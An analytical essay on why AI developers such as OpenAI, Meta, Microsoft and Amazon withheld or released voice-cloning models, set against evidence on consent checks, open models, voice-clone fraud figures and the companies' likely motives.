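On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that OpenAI had unveiled additional safety tools for the app two days earlier. OpenAI had signed a $1 billion deal with Disney in December, and Disney staff reportedly met OpenAI's team about a joint project half an hour before learning of the closure. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said the service for software developers would close on 24 September.

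Sora had caused alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere (AP, 2026), but OpenAI did not present the app's closure as a safety measure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. A second Axios article, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), calls such products unprofitable and links the decision to a possible stock market flotation. OpenAI also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work.

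Cost is a better explanation for Sora's closure than danger. Two days before closing it, OpenAI published new rules for Sora, including one that allowed photographs of other people, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought Sora too dangerous. Worries about deepfakes may still have made the decision easier, because moderating millions of videos costs money and scandals hurt a company preparing to sell shares.

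OpenAI kept the research team when it closed Sora. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) said the team would continue to work on "world simulation" to help robots carry out physical tasks. OpenAI gave up the product that made deepfakes but kept the research, which has more general uses. If it had closed Sora because it feared advanced AI, it would more likely have ended the research and kept the product.

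## Developers who released voice cloning, and whether the restraint of others reduced harm

While OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were withholding voice models, smaller companies were selling voice cloning to almost anyone who signed up. The best known is ElevenLabs, whose product generated the fake Biden call of January 2024.

### ElevenLabs, from public beta to $22 billion

ElevenLabs opened a public beta in January 2023, the same month that Microsoft published the method behind VALL-E but did not release the model. Within days, as Vice reported at the time, anonymous 4chan users were posting clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs then limited cloning to paying customers, whose payment details it could use to trace abusers. It later published a tool for checking whether a clip came from its own models. Neither measure required customers to show that the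 person whose voice they copied had agreed.

The early abuse did not slow ElevenLabs's growth for long. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that annual recurring revenue took 20 months to reach $100 million, ten more to reach $200 million, and another five to pass $330 million (Mehta, 2026, *ElevenLabs CEO says the voice AI startup crossed $330 million ARR*). By May 2026 it was above $500 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*. On 30 September, employees and existing investors sold shares at a price that valued the company at $22 billion, twice its value in February (Tech.eu, 2026, *ElevenLabs' valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer*). Investors had valued it at $9 million in its first funding round, in 2022.

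These figures therefore show no commercial damage to ElevenLabs from two public scandals. OpenAI or Microsoft might have suffered more from the same scandals, since each had other products and political relationships to protect. But a developer that withheld a voice model in 2024 because it expected such a scandal to ruin its business would have been too pessimistic, at least if it was a specialist firm like ElevenLabs.

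ElevenLabs (2026) gets 55% of its revenue from large organisations and attributes much of its growth to conversational agents, which answer customers by telephone or online. An insurer that wants such an agent would hardly object to recording a consent statement from the actor it hired for the voice. So the company could probably afford strict consent checks today, but they would have cost it more in 2023, when it was tiny and needed individual subscribers.

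### Six products and one employee's voice

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study of six voice-cloning services. It chose free or cheap services that took a range of approaches to misuse. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each service, using audio that was already public, as a stranger could have done. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), his Senate testimony for the organisation, reports that they succeeded easily with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. The researchers only had to declare, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the legal right to clone the voice.

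The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made the customer speak a particular phrase first. That was harder to cheat, though Consumer Reports thought a user could easily get around Descript's version, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT required only a name or an email address to open an account, so they would have had little to give an investigator.

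The four-out-of-six result is not an estimate for the whole industry. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on self-reported information, and that some companies did not reply. Consumer Reports also chose the six for their variety. The result still matters because the products were popular and a fraudster needs only one that works.

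In 2024 tests with politicians' voices, ElevenLabs was the only tool that blocked clones of British and American politicians, although it still copied prominent politicians from the European Union. Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies* reports that Speechify and PlayHT produced believable fakes in all 40 of their test runs. One tool added several sentences of its own to a fake warning in Biden's voice about a bomb threat at polling stations.

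Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for example by having the speaker read a unique script. It also asked them to collect credit card details, watermark their audio and offer a tool to detect it, block clones of influential people, and reject text containing phrases common in scams. Finally, it suggested that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. OpenAI and Microsoft come close to this by reviewing each customer before allowing custom voices.

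A week after the study, Consumer Reports asked the public to sign its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). The petition urges the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to finish a rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies liable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. More than a year later, on 16 April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and a fourth company, VEED, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She asked how they confirmed consent and how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules. She also asked what share of these users they had caught before, and what share after, the software generated a voice without consent. Answers to that last question would help to separate safeguards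 that prevent abuse from those that only record it.

ElevenLabs told a reporter it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and public figures, and automated and human reviews. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reported no immediate reply from the other three companies. A block on famous voices does not protect people like the ordinary employee whose voice Consumer Reports had cloned.

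### A script that nobody checks

Speechify had added another step by July 2026, when UCLA law students tested it for a consumer group. The software now showed the customer a script for the speaker to read aloud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the FTC and the states' attorneys general, alleges that the software never compared the recording with the script, so a user could say anything. A user could also skip the reading by uploading an audio file. Customers still declared their rights by ticking a box.

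The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed his, using samples of the required 5 to 60 seconds. They had Speechify's cloned and ready-made voices read texts from known scams. In one, a boss stuck in a meeting needed five $100 gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild begged for $5,000 in bail and asked that nobody tell Mum and Dad. They also cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had it repeat the New Hampshire message word for word, two and a half years after the original call. The cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, and the testers say Speechify charged for the full year, $228, at once.

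These allegations come from a group that wants regulators to act and that looked at only one company. Still, anyone with an account could easily check the claims about the script and the tick box. If those claims are right, Speechify's safeguard had come to resemble OpenAI's consent recording without providing the same protection.

### xAI's custom voices

xAI started offering custom voices in May 2026. It needs a few seconds of audio and applies two checks. First, the speaker reads a verification phrase, and speech-recognition software transcribes it and compares it with the expected words in real time. Then the system computes a speaker embedding, the numerical description of a voice, from the phrase and another from the full recording, and confirms that both come from the same person.

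The first check closes the gap the consumer group found at Speechify. The second stops a fraudster from reading the phrase himself and then supplying a recording of someone else. Social Media Today warns that the process is not foolproof, and that a company may still hold a clone of an employee who has left, a problem no check at sign-up can solve. OpenAI's and Microsoft's consent recordings have the same limit, since they show only that the speaker agreed at the start.

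As with OpenAI's check, someone could try to pass xAI's by having another company's clone read the phrase. This weakness is less serious than it first appears, because a fraudster with a clone that good can already use it for a telephone call, and gains from xAI's service only if its voices are better or more convenient. A working consent check still prevents fraudsters from using a product as their first cloning tool, which is most of what a single developer can achieve.

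xAI did not spend a year or two in a limited preview as OpenAI had. By 2026 it could copy a method of verification that others had already developed, and the capability was on sale in many places. Social Media Today concludes that voice cloning may be inevitable, and that the best realistic outcome is some verification at the large platforms.

### Models that anyone can run

Consent checks cannot constrain people who run a model on their own computers. By late 2025, the models available to them included F5-TTS, which is built on Voicebox's method, and copies of the recalled VibeVoice. Resemble AI, one of the two companies that had required a spoken phrase in the Consumer Reports test, also released an open-weight model in 2025. The model, Chatterbox, clones a voice from a few seconds of speech and carries the permissive MIT licence. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in January 2026 under the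 similar Apache 2.0 licence, needs three seconds. Both licences allow commercial use.

Resemble AI built an inaudible watermark into Chatterbox, but a user who has the code can remove that step. The company verified consent on its website but gave away Chatterbox, which doesn't require consent. It may have reasoned that it is responsible for the service on its website, and that Chatterbox adds little to what was already free. The second reason becomes stronger with every release, which is why open models tend to accumulate, as they did after Stable Diffusion.

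A hosted voice-cloning product leaves evidence of who used it, as it did when a paying ElevenLabs customer generated the voice in the Biden call. Someone who runs an open model at home has no account for a company to close and no payment record for the police to request. Developers therefore have more reason to withhold weights than to withhold a hosted service, even if the voices sound the same.

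### The Biden call and who paid for it

By 25 January 2024, days after the New Hampshire call, the security company Pindrop had published an analysis identifying the speech engine used to make it. The Federal Communications Commission later penalised the political consultant who ordered the call and the company that carried it. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against the consultant, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

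On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the call, the same commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, that act forbids callers to play artificial or recorded voices to people who have not consented. The ruling required no new law and gave the states a clearer basis for suing robocallers.

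The ruling applies to callers and places no duty on the company that sells the cloning tool. It also does little about live scam calls from abroad, where the criminals were already breaking the law. The Consumer Federation of America wants to hold toolmakers such as Speechify liable. It expects Speechify to rely on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. It argues that Speechify helps create the cloned speech and should be responsible for its own design and marketing. If courts agreed, a weak consent check would become a legal risk, and developers would have a reason for caution regardless of their views about AI.

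### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

In the newest official American total, the FBI put reported losses to AI-related fraud at $893 million for 2025, but most of that is not known to involve cloned voices. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%. Criminals running these scams often use AI to hold thousands of slightly different text conversations, although some also use fake videos and voices of celebrities. Scams that impersonate a company executive or supplier took $30 million, and those involving fake jobs or job applicants took nearly $13 million. The category closest to the feared use of voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it, about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

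That figure could be too low or too high. It depends on victims reporting fraud, which many never do, and those fooled by a good clone may not know that AI was involved. The FBI makes this last point about investment scams, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". But some complainants must blame AI for an ordinary impostor with a muffled voice, since nobody examines a recording of most of these calls. Callers pretended to be grandchildren long before they could use software to do it. The FBI did not record AI as a separate factor before 2025, so its figures cannot show a trend.

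FTC figures cover a longer period but do not separate out scams that used AI. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Consumer Reports puts the 2023 total at nearly $3 billion. Most of the increase had therefore happened by the end of 2023, the year ElevenLabs launched its first product. Cheap voice cloning may have made later scams more effective, but it cannot have caused most of the increase.

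Financial loss is also an incomplete measure of harm. A high-school athletic director in Maryland reportedly used a voice-cloning tool to fake a recording of his principal making racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance. Fraud statistics would not include that case, or the parents who heard a child screaming on the phone but paid nothing.

### Why listening harder does not help

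Barrington and colleagues' experiment suggests that people cannot protect themselves by ear. Listeners who heard single clips missed 39% of the clones and wrongly called 33% of the real voices artificial. Suppose 1% of calls that seem to come from a relative are clones. Out of 10,000 such calls, a listener with these error rates would catch 61 of the 100 clones but also reject about 3,270 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Less than 2% of the calls that sounded fake would be fake, so a sensible person would soon stop trusting that impression.

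Relatives know each other's voices, so they may detect fakes better than people in an experiment. But Consumer Reports collected accounts from its members of people who mistook a caller for a relative. A man with over 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work believed that he was talking to his nephew. A woman in New York went to her bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who told her it was a scam, because she was sure she had heard her grandson's voice. Nobody has confirmed that these callers used cloning software.

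Most people who escaped noticed something other than the sound of the voice. One grandmother knew that her grandson called her "Gramma Beth" and had no reason to be in New Jersey. A grandfather reasoned that his grandchild's mother would have rung him. A parent checked a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. These checks work just as well against a perfect clone, and families, banks and telephone companies can learn them. The best argument for delaying a release is that it gives them time to do so, provided that they use it.

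### Ten developers and one release

The unilateralist's curse suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. Suppose that ten developers can each build a good voice cloner, and that each independently has a 0.2 probability of releasing it. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

If one of the ten resolves never to release, the probability that at least one of the other nine will is still 1 − 0.8^9, or about 0.87. Seven of the ten would have to do the same to bring it below one half. One developer's restraint therefore prevents almost none of the expected harm if all of that harm comes from the technology becoming available somewhere.

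The calculation fits voice cloning less well than it fits a secret. A secret is out once anyone publishes it, but each additional voice-cloning product can add users and harm. Suppose one developer has finished its model and is deciding whether to release it, while the other nine each still have a 0.2 chance of releasing theirs.

| | The developer releases | The developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
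| Probability of at least one release | 100% | 87% |
| Expected number of releases | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Withholding reduces the expected harm by 13% if only the first release matters, and by 36% if every release does equal harm. For voice cloning, the reduction is probably between these figures, because later products mostly serve people who could have used the first, though some reach new users or work better. A free, polished tool inside a popular chatbot would add more harm than another research model that takes an engineer an afternoon to install.

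The simple version also leaves out time. If each developer has a 0.2 chance of releasing within a year, and releases come at random moments, the first release from ten developers will take about five and a half months on average. With nine developers, it will take about six. One developer holding out therefore delays the first release by about 18 days, which is not long enough for a bank to redesign how it identifies callers. If five of the ten hold out, the average wait is nearly eleven months. Delay becomes useful mainly when several developers choose it together, but the model treats their decisions as independent and so leaves out the possibility that they influence one another.

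### Did withholding reduce harm?

In most of these cases, another developer had already released voice cloning. ElevenLabs was selling cloned voices before Meta announced Voicebox, more than a year before OpenAI announced its limited preview of Voice Engine, and before Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft could no longer keep voice cloning off the market, but their decisions affected how many tools there were, how good they were and how easily people could use them.

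Withholding arguably achieved nothing, because fraudsters could easily clone voices anyway. The Consumer Reports test showed that in 2025 a public recording of a stranger and a ticked box were enough to clone the stranger's voice. Cloning services charged very little compared with a $5,000 bail payment, and open models were free. A criminal refused by OpenAI could use several other services, and there is no sign that fraudsters had trouble getting cloned voices. Withholding may even have backfired, because it left honest customers to companies with weaker checks and helped those companies grow.

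The time gained by withholding was not always used well either. In March 2024 OpenAI urged banks and governments to prepare. A year later the FTC still had not finished its rule on impersonating individuals, and two years later a senator was still asking companies how they verified consent. The Federal Communications Commission acted within weeks, but only after a faked voice had reached thousands of voters. Publicised abuse seems to have prompted more adaptation than warnings from companies with unreleased models. That is an uncomfortable argument for release, because it relies on harm to early victims to make everyone else adapt.

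On the other hand, a large company's product could have reached people who would never have looked for a specialist one. Many misuses of voice cloning are impulsive and personal, like the one in Maryland, and small obstacles such as a subscription or an installation probably deter some of them. Withholding weights also kept at least a few strong models away from users nobody could trace. The large developers that waited later introduced better consent checks than those in most of the products Consumer Reports tested, although they might have built those checks anyway.

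How much harm developers prevented by holding back depends on what they would otherwise have released. OpenAI's abandoned launch of March 2024 would have admitted only 100 selected developers, so cancelling it can have prevented very little fraud. There is no sign that OpenAI planned to give every ChatGPT user free cloning with only a box to tick, a release whose cancellation could have prevented much more. Meta is a clearer case, because the realistic alternative to withholding Voicebox was to publish its code and weights, as Meta had done with other models. That would have made a strong, untraceable voice cloner available up to 16 months before F5-TTS.

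The fraud figures cannot show whether withholding reduced harm, because nobody recorded cloned voices separately before and after any of these decisions. It probably reduced harm a little, more because companies did not publish open weights than because they delayed hosted services. The recorded losses from distress scams also limit the likely financial benefit. Even if actual losses in 2025 were ten times what victims reported, they would total about $50 million, and releasing the withheld models would have accounted for only part of any increase.

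## Why the developers held back: five explanations tested

The developers published little about how they decided to withhold these models, so outsiders have to infer their motives mostly from what they did. At least five explanations are plausible. The developers may have worried that fakes would harm people, or that they themselves would be blamed. They may have feared lawsuits. They may have held back because they gave up little by doing so and kept a valuable model away from competitors. Or they may have wanted the attention that comes with a model "too dangerous to release". Several could be true at once, but they predict different behaviour.

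### Eight decisions compared

Amazon made a similar decision in February 2024, when its researchers presented BASE TTS, a one-billion-parameter speech model that can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) wrote in *BASE TTS* that they had decided against open-sourcing the model "as a precautionary measure" because people might misuse this ability.

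| Model | What the developer withheld | Reason given | What it gave up | What rivals offered | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Public access | Harassment, deception | Early sales | Midjourney from July, Stable Diffusion from August | Open to everyone by late September 2022 |
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | Code and public demo | Misuse, flawed training data | No existing sales | DALL-E 2, then the same rivals | Google was building image generation into products by 2023 |
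| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | Model and code | Misuse | Goodwill among researchers | Cloning from ElevenLabs | Apparently still withheld; Meta launched dubbing in 2025 |
| BASE TTS (Amazon, February 2024) | Model | Misuse | Goodwill among researchers | ElevenLabs, several open models | Amazon sold preset voices based on it |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | General access to cloning | Misuse, election year | Sales at prices already set | ElevenLabs and other start-ups | Cloning for eligible customers, with newer models, from December 2025 |
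| VASA-1 (Microsoft, April 2024) | Demo, product and further details | No certainty of responsible use | No existing sales | Commercial avatars | Model withheld; Microsoft offers photo avatars to approved customers |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | Model | "Purely a research project", with a warning about misuse | No existing sales | ElevenLabs and other start-ups | Microsoft sold cloning with another model from April 2026 |
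| VibeVoice (Microsoft, September 2025) | Larger model and code, after releasing them | Use outside the stated intent | Little, since it was free | F5-TTS and other open models | Copies stayed online |

The sample is small, with eight decisions by five companies, and includes only models that the companies chose to announce. Still, OpenAI released the products it could easily sell, DALL-E 2 within four months and voice cloning after 21 months. Developers mostly kept their research models closed and offered something similar in a form they controlled. The original Voice Engine may never become a public voice cloner, because OpenAI has moved on to newer models. In October 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was retiring its legacy text-to-speech models (Snell, 2026, *OpenAI silences familiar voices*).

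### What the companies have said about their motives

OpenAI made the most informative statement when it announced the Voice Engine preview. According to The Japan Times (2024), a spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told reporters it planned to admit up to 100 developers, but by the time of the announcement it had shared the model with only about ten.

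OpenAI's managers had therefore found the larger release acceptable in an election year, more than a month after the fake Biden call. They already knew about both the election and the call in March, so the reaction of outsiders probably mattered more. Those outsiders may have convinced OpenAI that people would get hurt, or may have made it clear that they would blame OpenAI. The groups the spokesperson named included officials who could regulate OpenAI and creative workers who already distrusted the technology. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that performers' fear of losing dubbing work had contributed to the 2023 actors' strike.

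Chris Smith, writing for BGR in 2025, approved of OpenAI's continuing delay but suspected a self-interested motive. He suggested that the company may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year. He was guessing from outside, but he had no wish to make OpenAI look bad.

Meta's explanation is too general to show why it withheld Voicebox. Entrepreneur quotes Meta's researchers as saying they had to balance "openness with responsibility". They could have said the same about almost any model, including the ones Meta released.

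### Concern for the people harmed

People who build a voice cloner are the first to hear how convincing it is, and their own relatives could be fooled by it, so at least some of them probably worry about fraud. If concern for victims explained the decision to withhold a model, the developer would be most careful where the harm is worst, and would accept some disadvantage to protect strangers. It would also stay careful after rivals had released similar products, as long as its own product would add victims.

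OpenAI's behaviour partly fits the explanation that developers held back because they feared blame. Its watermark on Voice Engine's output could tie the company to a scandal, so a company that feared only blame might have preferred not to add one. But a watermark can also help a company argue that a fake without one came from somewhere else.

OpenAI also remained cautious after its rivals released voice-cloning tools. xAI lets customers clone their own voices and use the copies at no extra cost, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature*, and Google's *Voice replication*, a page for software developers, describes how to copy a speaker's voice through the Gemini API. OpenAI still restricts the cloning of recorded voices to approved customers, and presumably loses some business as a result. On 16 October 2026 it opened prompt-to-voice, which creates a voice from a description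 instead of a recording, to all API customers. menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d'IA à partir d'une simple description* stresses that the new tool does not let users freely clone someone's voice. Stricter limits on copying real voices than on inventing new ones are what one would expect if OpenAI was worried about impersonation.

The severity of harm to each victim does less to explain whom the developers chose to protect. OpenAI gave public figures the strongest protection, though the victims of distress scams are ordinary families. Visibility explains this choice better, but the two explanations are hard to separate because the harm of misleading a whole electorate is both serious and conspicuous.

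Developers were also inconsistent in ways that a general concern for victims would not explain. Smith points out that by May 2025, OpenAI had launched a new image generator in ChatGPT under looser safety policies, and users were making deepfakes with it while OpenAI was still withholding Voice Engine. Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2 and then published VibeVoice, another voice cloner. OpenAI could argue that a cloned voice can talk a frightened parent into sending money and a picture usually can't, but Microsoft could not use that argument because both of its models produced speech.

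### Fear of blame

A large company with many products and political relationships has more to lose from a scandal than a specialist like ElevenLabs. If reputational risk explains why developers held back, we would expect large companies to withhold models and small ones to release them, and most of the cases fit.

The reputational explanation also predicts that a company will become more cautious when important people are paying attention, and will relax once its product is one of many. Voice Engine fits both predictions. OpenAI cut back its plan after hearing from outsiders, and expanded custom voices once several large companies were selling voice cloning, when a fake made with its version would have drawn less attention to OpenAI. But it had also introduced a consent check by then, so a company worried only about victims might have relaxed too.

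Fear of blame explains why Microsoft recalled VibeVoice better than it explains why Microsoft released it. The recall at least made Microsoft's disapproval public. But if Microsoft had been protecting its reputation from the start, it would hardly have put its name on a free voice cloner under a licence that let anyone use it. Probably nobody at Microsoft expected much trouble from a research release.

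OpenAI's 2025 image generator also counts against this explanation. Fake pictures are easy to share and journalists can print them, so they should worry a company concerned about its reputation at least as much as a fake private phone call would. OpenAI accepted that risk for a feature that was popular with ChatGPT users. It may have feared embarrassment from both products but had more to gain from the image generator.

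### Legal risk

Large companies are attractive defendants. One that releases a voice model can be sued by people whose recordings trained it, by people whose voices customers copy, and perhaps by fraud victims. If legal risk drove the decisions, companies should set their restrictions along legal boundaries and loosen them once speakers have given consent that a court would accept.

Meta's exclusion of Illinois and Texas from the Audiobox demo follows legal boundaries exactly. OpenAI's release terms also look like lawyers' work. Each speaker must read a sentence consenting to "OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". It does not mention the customer or what the customer may have the voice say. The sentence should help OpenAI if the speaker later objects that nobody asked permission, but it gives the speaker little control over how the synthetic voice is used.

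Consent checks prevent much of the fraud that worries outsiders, so a company trying to protect victims would also adopt them. But OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed more about these checks, which also reduce their own liability, than about measures that mainly help outsiders, such as a list of barred voices or a detector.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation for the original decisions to withhold. The source of Voice Engine's training data was a sensitive subject while the New York Times was suing OpenAI over its text tools. In a TechCrunch interview that Slator quotes, Jeff Harris of OpenAI's product staff would say only that the company had used "a mix of licensed and publicly available data". But OpenAI was already selling preset voices made with the same model. Anyone with a claim over the training data could have sued over those, so withholding voice cloning gave OpenAI little protection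 from such claims.

Harris also said that OpenAI discarded customers' 15-second samples after completing each request, which may have reduced its risk under laws that regulate stored voiceprints. OpenAI's current service saves each custom voice for reuse, but only after the speaker has recorded consent. The change suggests that legal advice shaped how OpenAI offered voice cloning, but it does not show that such advice had kept the product off the market. Biometric laws also do not explain why Meta withheld Voicebox, since Meta could have published the weights without collecting anyone's recordings.

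### Little to lose, or something to keep

Voicebox, VALL-E 2, VASA-1 and BASE TTS were research models without customers. The researchers had already received credit for their papers, and their employers would have earned nothing directly by giving the models away. Most companies keep most of their software private, so withholding these models may need little special explanation. On this view, misuse was a respectable reason for a decision the companies would have made anyway.

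BASE TTS is a good test because Amazon found a commercial use for it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, later added a "generative engine" to Polly, its text-to-speech service. AWS's *A new generative engine and three voices are now generally available* says the engine uses BASE technology, and AWS's *Generative voices* describes the engine's design in almost the same words as the research paper. Customers could choose from three preset voices, Ruth, Matthew and Amy.

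Some readers had already suspected a commercial motive. On the Hugging Face page for *BASE TTS*, one was "really tired of seeing this excuse in speech generation models", another called it "virtue signalling" by a company that wanted to keep the model for itself, and a third asked when the technology would reach AWS. These are only comments on a web page, but the suspicion was reasonable. Amazon had its own product, Polly, to protect, and open weights would have helped anyone competing with it.

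Łajszczak and colleagues compared BASE TTS with three models that people could already download, and their results help show how much a public release would have added to the danger.

| Measure | BASE TTS | Tortoise | Bark | YourTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the speaker, by software | 92.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| Word error rate | 6.5% | 8.0% | 19.2% | 16.3% |

BASE TTS imitated voices only slightly more closely than Bark, according to the software. Its other advantages were larger. It made about a third as many word errors, and listeners rated its male American voice 72 out of 100 for quality, compared with 46 for Bark's. Those improvements matter to customers at least as much as to fraudsters. But BASE TTS could start speaking after a tenth of a second, whereas the kind of decoder used in Tortoise has to generate a whole passage first. That speed would help someone fake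 a live phone call, so Amazon's worry had some basis.

Commercial secrecy also doesn't explain why AWS launched Polly's generative engine with preset voices rather than voice cloning. Amazon could have sold cloning through Polly without releasing the weights, as ElevenLabs did with its own models. BASE TTS takes the speaker's identity from a reference recording, so letting customers supply the recording would have been technically simple. AWS was still adding preset voices two years after the paper, when its *Amazon Polly expands Generative TTS engine with 10 new voices* (2026) announced voices for eight languages and accents, from New Zealand English to Swiss German. Secrecy is enough to explain why Amazon did not publish the model, but its choice of preset voices suggests that it also wanted to avoid impersonation, whatever its reason.

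OpenAI had more to lose by withholding Voice Engine. ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and said that more than 40% of the Fortune 500 used its products, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Slator reported that OpenAI planned to charge about $1 per hour of speech, while ElevenLabs charged $11 for 100,000 characters. If a minute of speech takes about 1,000 characters, that is roughly $6.60 an hour. OpenAI could have entered a growing market at less than a sixth of its best-known rival's price, though with fewer options for adjusting the voice.

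The delay was a real but limited sacrifice for OpenAI, which kept selling preset voices and would have had only 100 customers in the first batch. It also had larger products than text-to-speech. Delaying a side business for 21 months is stronger evidence of caution than leaving a research prototype unpublished, but much weaker evidence than withholding OpenAI's main product would be.

### Publicity

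A company that withholds a model makes a claim about its quality that outsiders cannot check. When Meta withheld Voicebox, it got credit for both skill and responsibility. Meta never called the model too dangerous to release, but journalists did. TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release* concluded that Meta must believe the model could fool most people, because the company was keeping it from the public. Laptop Mag's *You can’t use Meta‘s Voicebox AI* also called the model too dangerous, and congratulated the company: "Hats off to Meta on this one."

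OpenAI benefited from publicity in the same way. Slator describes the New York Times's coverage of Voice Engine as breathless. It also quotes a commentator who, after learning that OpenAI had had the model since 2022, hinted that the company might already have secretly achieved artificial general intelligence.

If companies had withheld these models for publicity, they would have emphasized the danger more. Amazon gave its reason in one sentence of an ethics statement at the end of a technical paper. Meta and Microsoft were similarly brief about Voicebox and VALL-E 2. OpenAI wrote at length about the risks of Voice Engine, but it had briefed reporters that month in preparation for a larger release, so it would have gotten publicity anyway.

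A desire for publicity better explains why companies announced these models than why they withheld them. A company that only wanted to prevent fraud could have said nothing, which would have given other engineers less to copy. But researchers also publish to earn credit from colleagues and improve their job prospects. OpenAI had a defensible reason for its announcement too, since banks could not prepare for convincing clones without knowing about them. The attention was probably a welcome side effect.

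### How self-interest can protect other people

A concern for reputation doesn't justify dismissing the developers' restraint. A company fears for its reputation because other people would be angry about harm to someone, so that fear can lead it to take the harm into account even if its decision-makers care little about the victims.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn the company a profit *B* and do harm worth *H* to other people, and that a share *t* of the harm comes back to the company as lost customers, fines or political trouble. Leaving aside the benefits to users, a company that cares about other people's losses as much as its own would withhold the model when

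H > B.

A company that cares only about itself would withhold it when

t·H > B.

If *t* is close to 1, the selfish company and the caring one make the same choice. If *t* is 0.1, the selfish company will release any model whose harm is less than ten times its profit. The value of *t* can also exceed 1, as it probably did when OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice.

*t* is high for a fake of a president, because journalists and investigators will look for the tool behind it. It is close to zero for a grandmother who loses $5,000 over the telephone, since she will probably never know which product the caller used, or whether he used one. Self-interest therefore protects famous people better than private ones, and OpenAI's safeguards roughly follow this pattern. The liability rules that consumer groups want would raise *t* for private victims, as would watermarks if investigators could check the recording.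 Such measures work whether a company's motives are good or bad.

Concern for victims and self-interest may also depend on each other. An employee who is worried about fraud victims has a better chance of delaying a launch by warning of bad press for the company. The delay protects users and bystanders equally, whichever argument persuades the manager. But a company that was worried only about bad press will lose interest in the victims once the coverage ends.

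### Explanations that the public record cannot separate

When a company runs a service itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it held back out of concern for victims or fear of blame. Both motives lead to consent checks, access limited to approved customers, and special protection for politicians. Both also allow the company to relax its restrictions once it has better safeguards and rivals sell the same thing. OpenAI's statement that outside feedback changed its mind fits either motive.

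Fear of blame and fear of lawsuits are also hard to separate, since a scandal often brings both. The clearest sign of legal advice is access that differs between states, as with Audiobox, but this evidence is missing when a company treats all its customers alike. There were both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights of VALL-E 2 and BASE TTS private, so those decisions don't show which the companies would have chosen if the two had conflicted.

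The developers may not have had a single motive. A researcher could have worried about fraud, a lawyer about voiceprints and a press officer about the election, and all three could have agreed to the same decision. Internal messages would show which objections came up first and which ones managers took seriously, and the lawsuit over Voicebox's training data could make some of Meta's public. It would also be useful evidence if a company had given up a profitable voice product to prevent harm that nobody could have traced to it, but none of the eight decisions was of that kind.

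## What the restraint says about judgments of catastrophic risk

People inside the leading AI companies may have private evidence that catastrophic risk is high, and their refusals to release voice models may be one of the few signs of it that outsiders can see. One commentator on Voice Engine offered a less careful version of this idea, hinting that OpenAI might already have secretly achieved artificial general intelligence.

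These companies publish warnings about advanced AI, so we don't need a withheld voice model as evidence that they take catastrophic risk seriously. The hypothesis is interesting only if insiders have unpublished evidence, such as test results from unreleased models, that would make an informed outsider considerably more worried.

### How far one refusal should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* the observation, here a company's decision, then

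new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If companies with and without private evidence of catastrophe are equally likely to make the decision, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from the decision.

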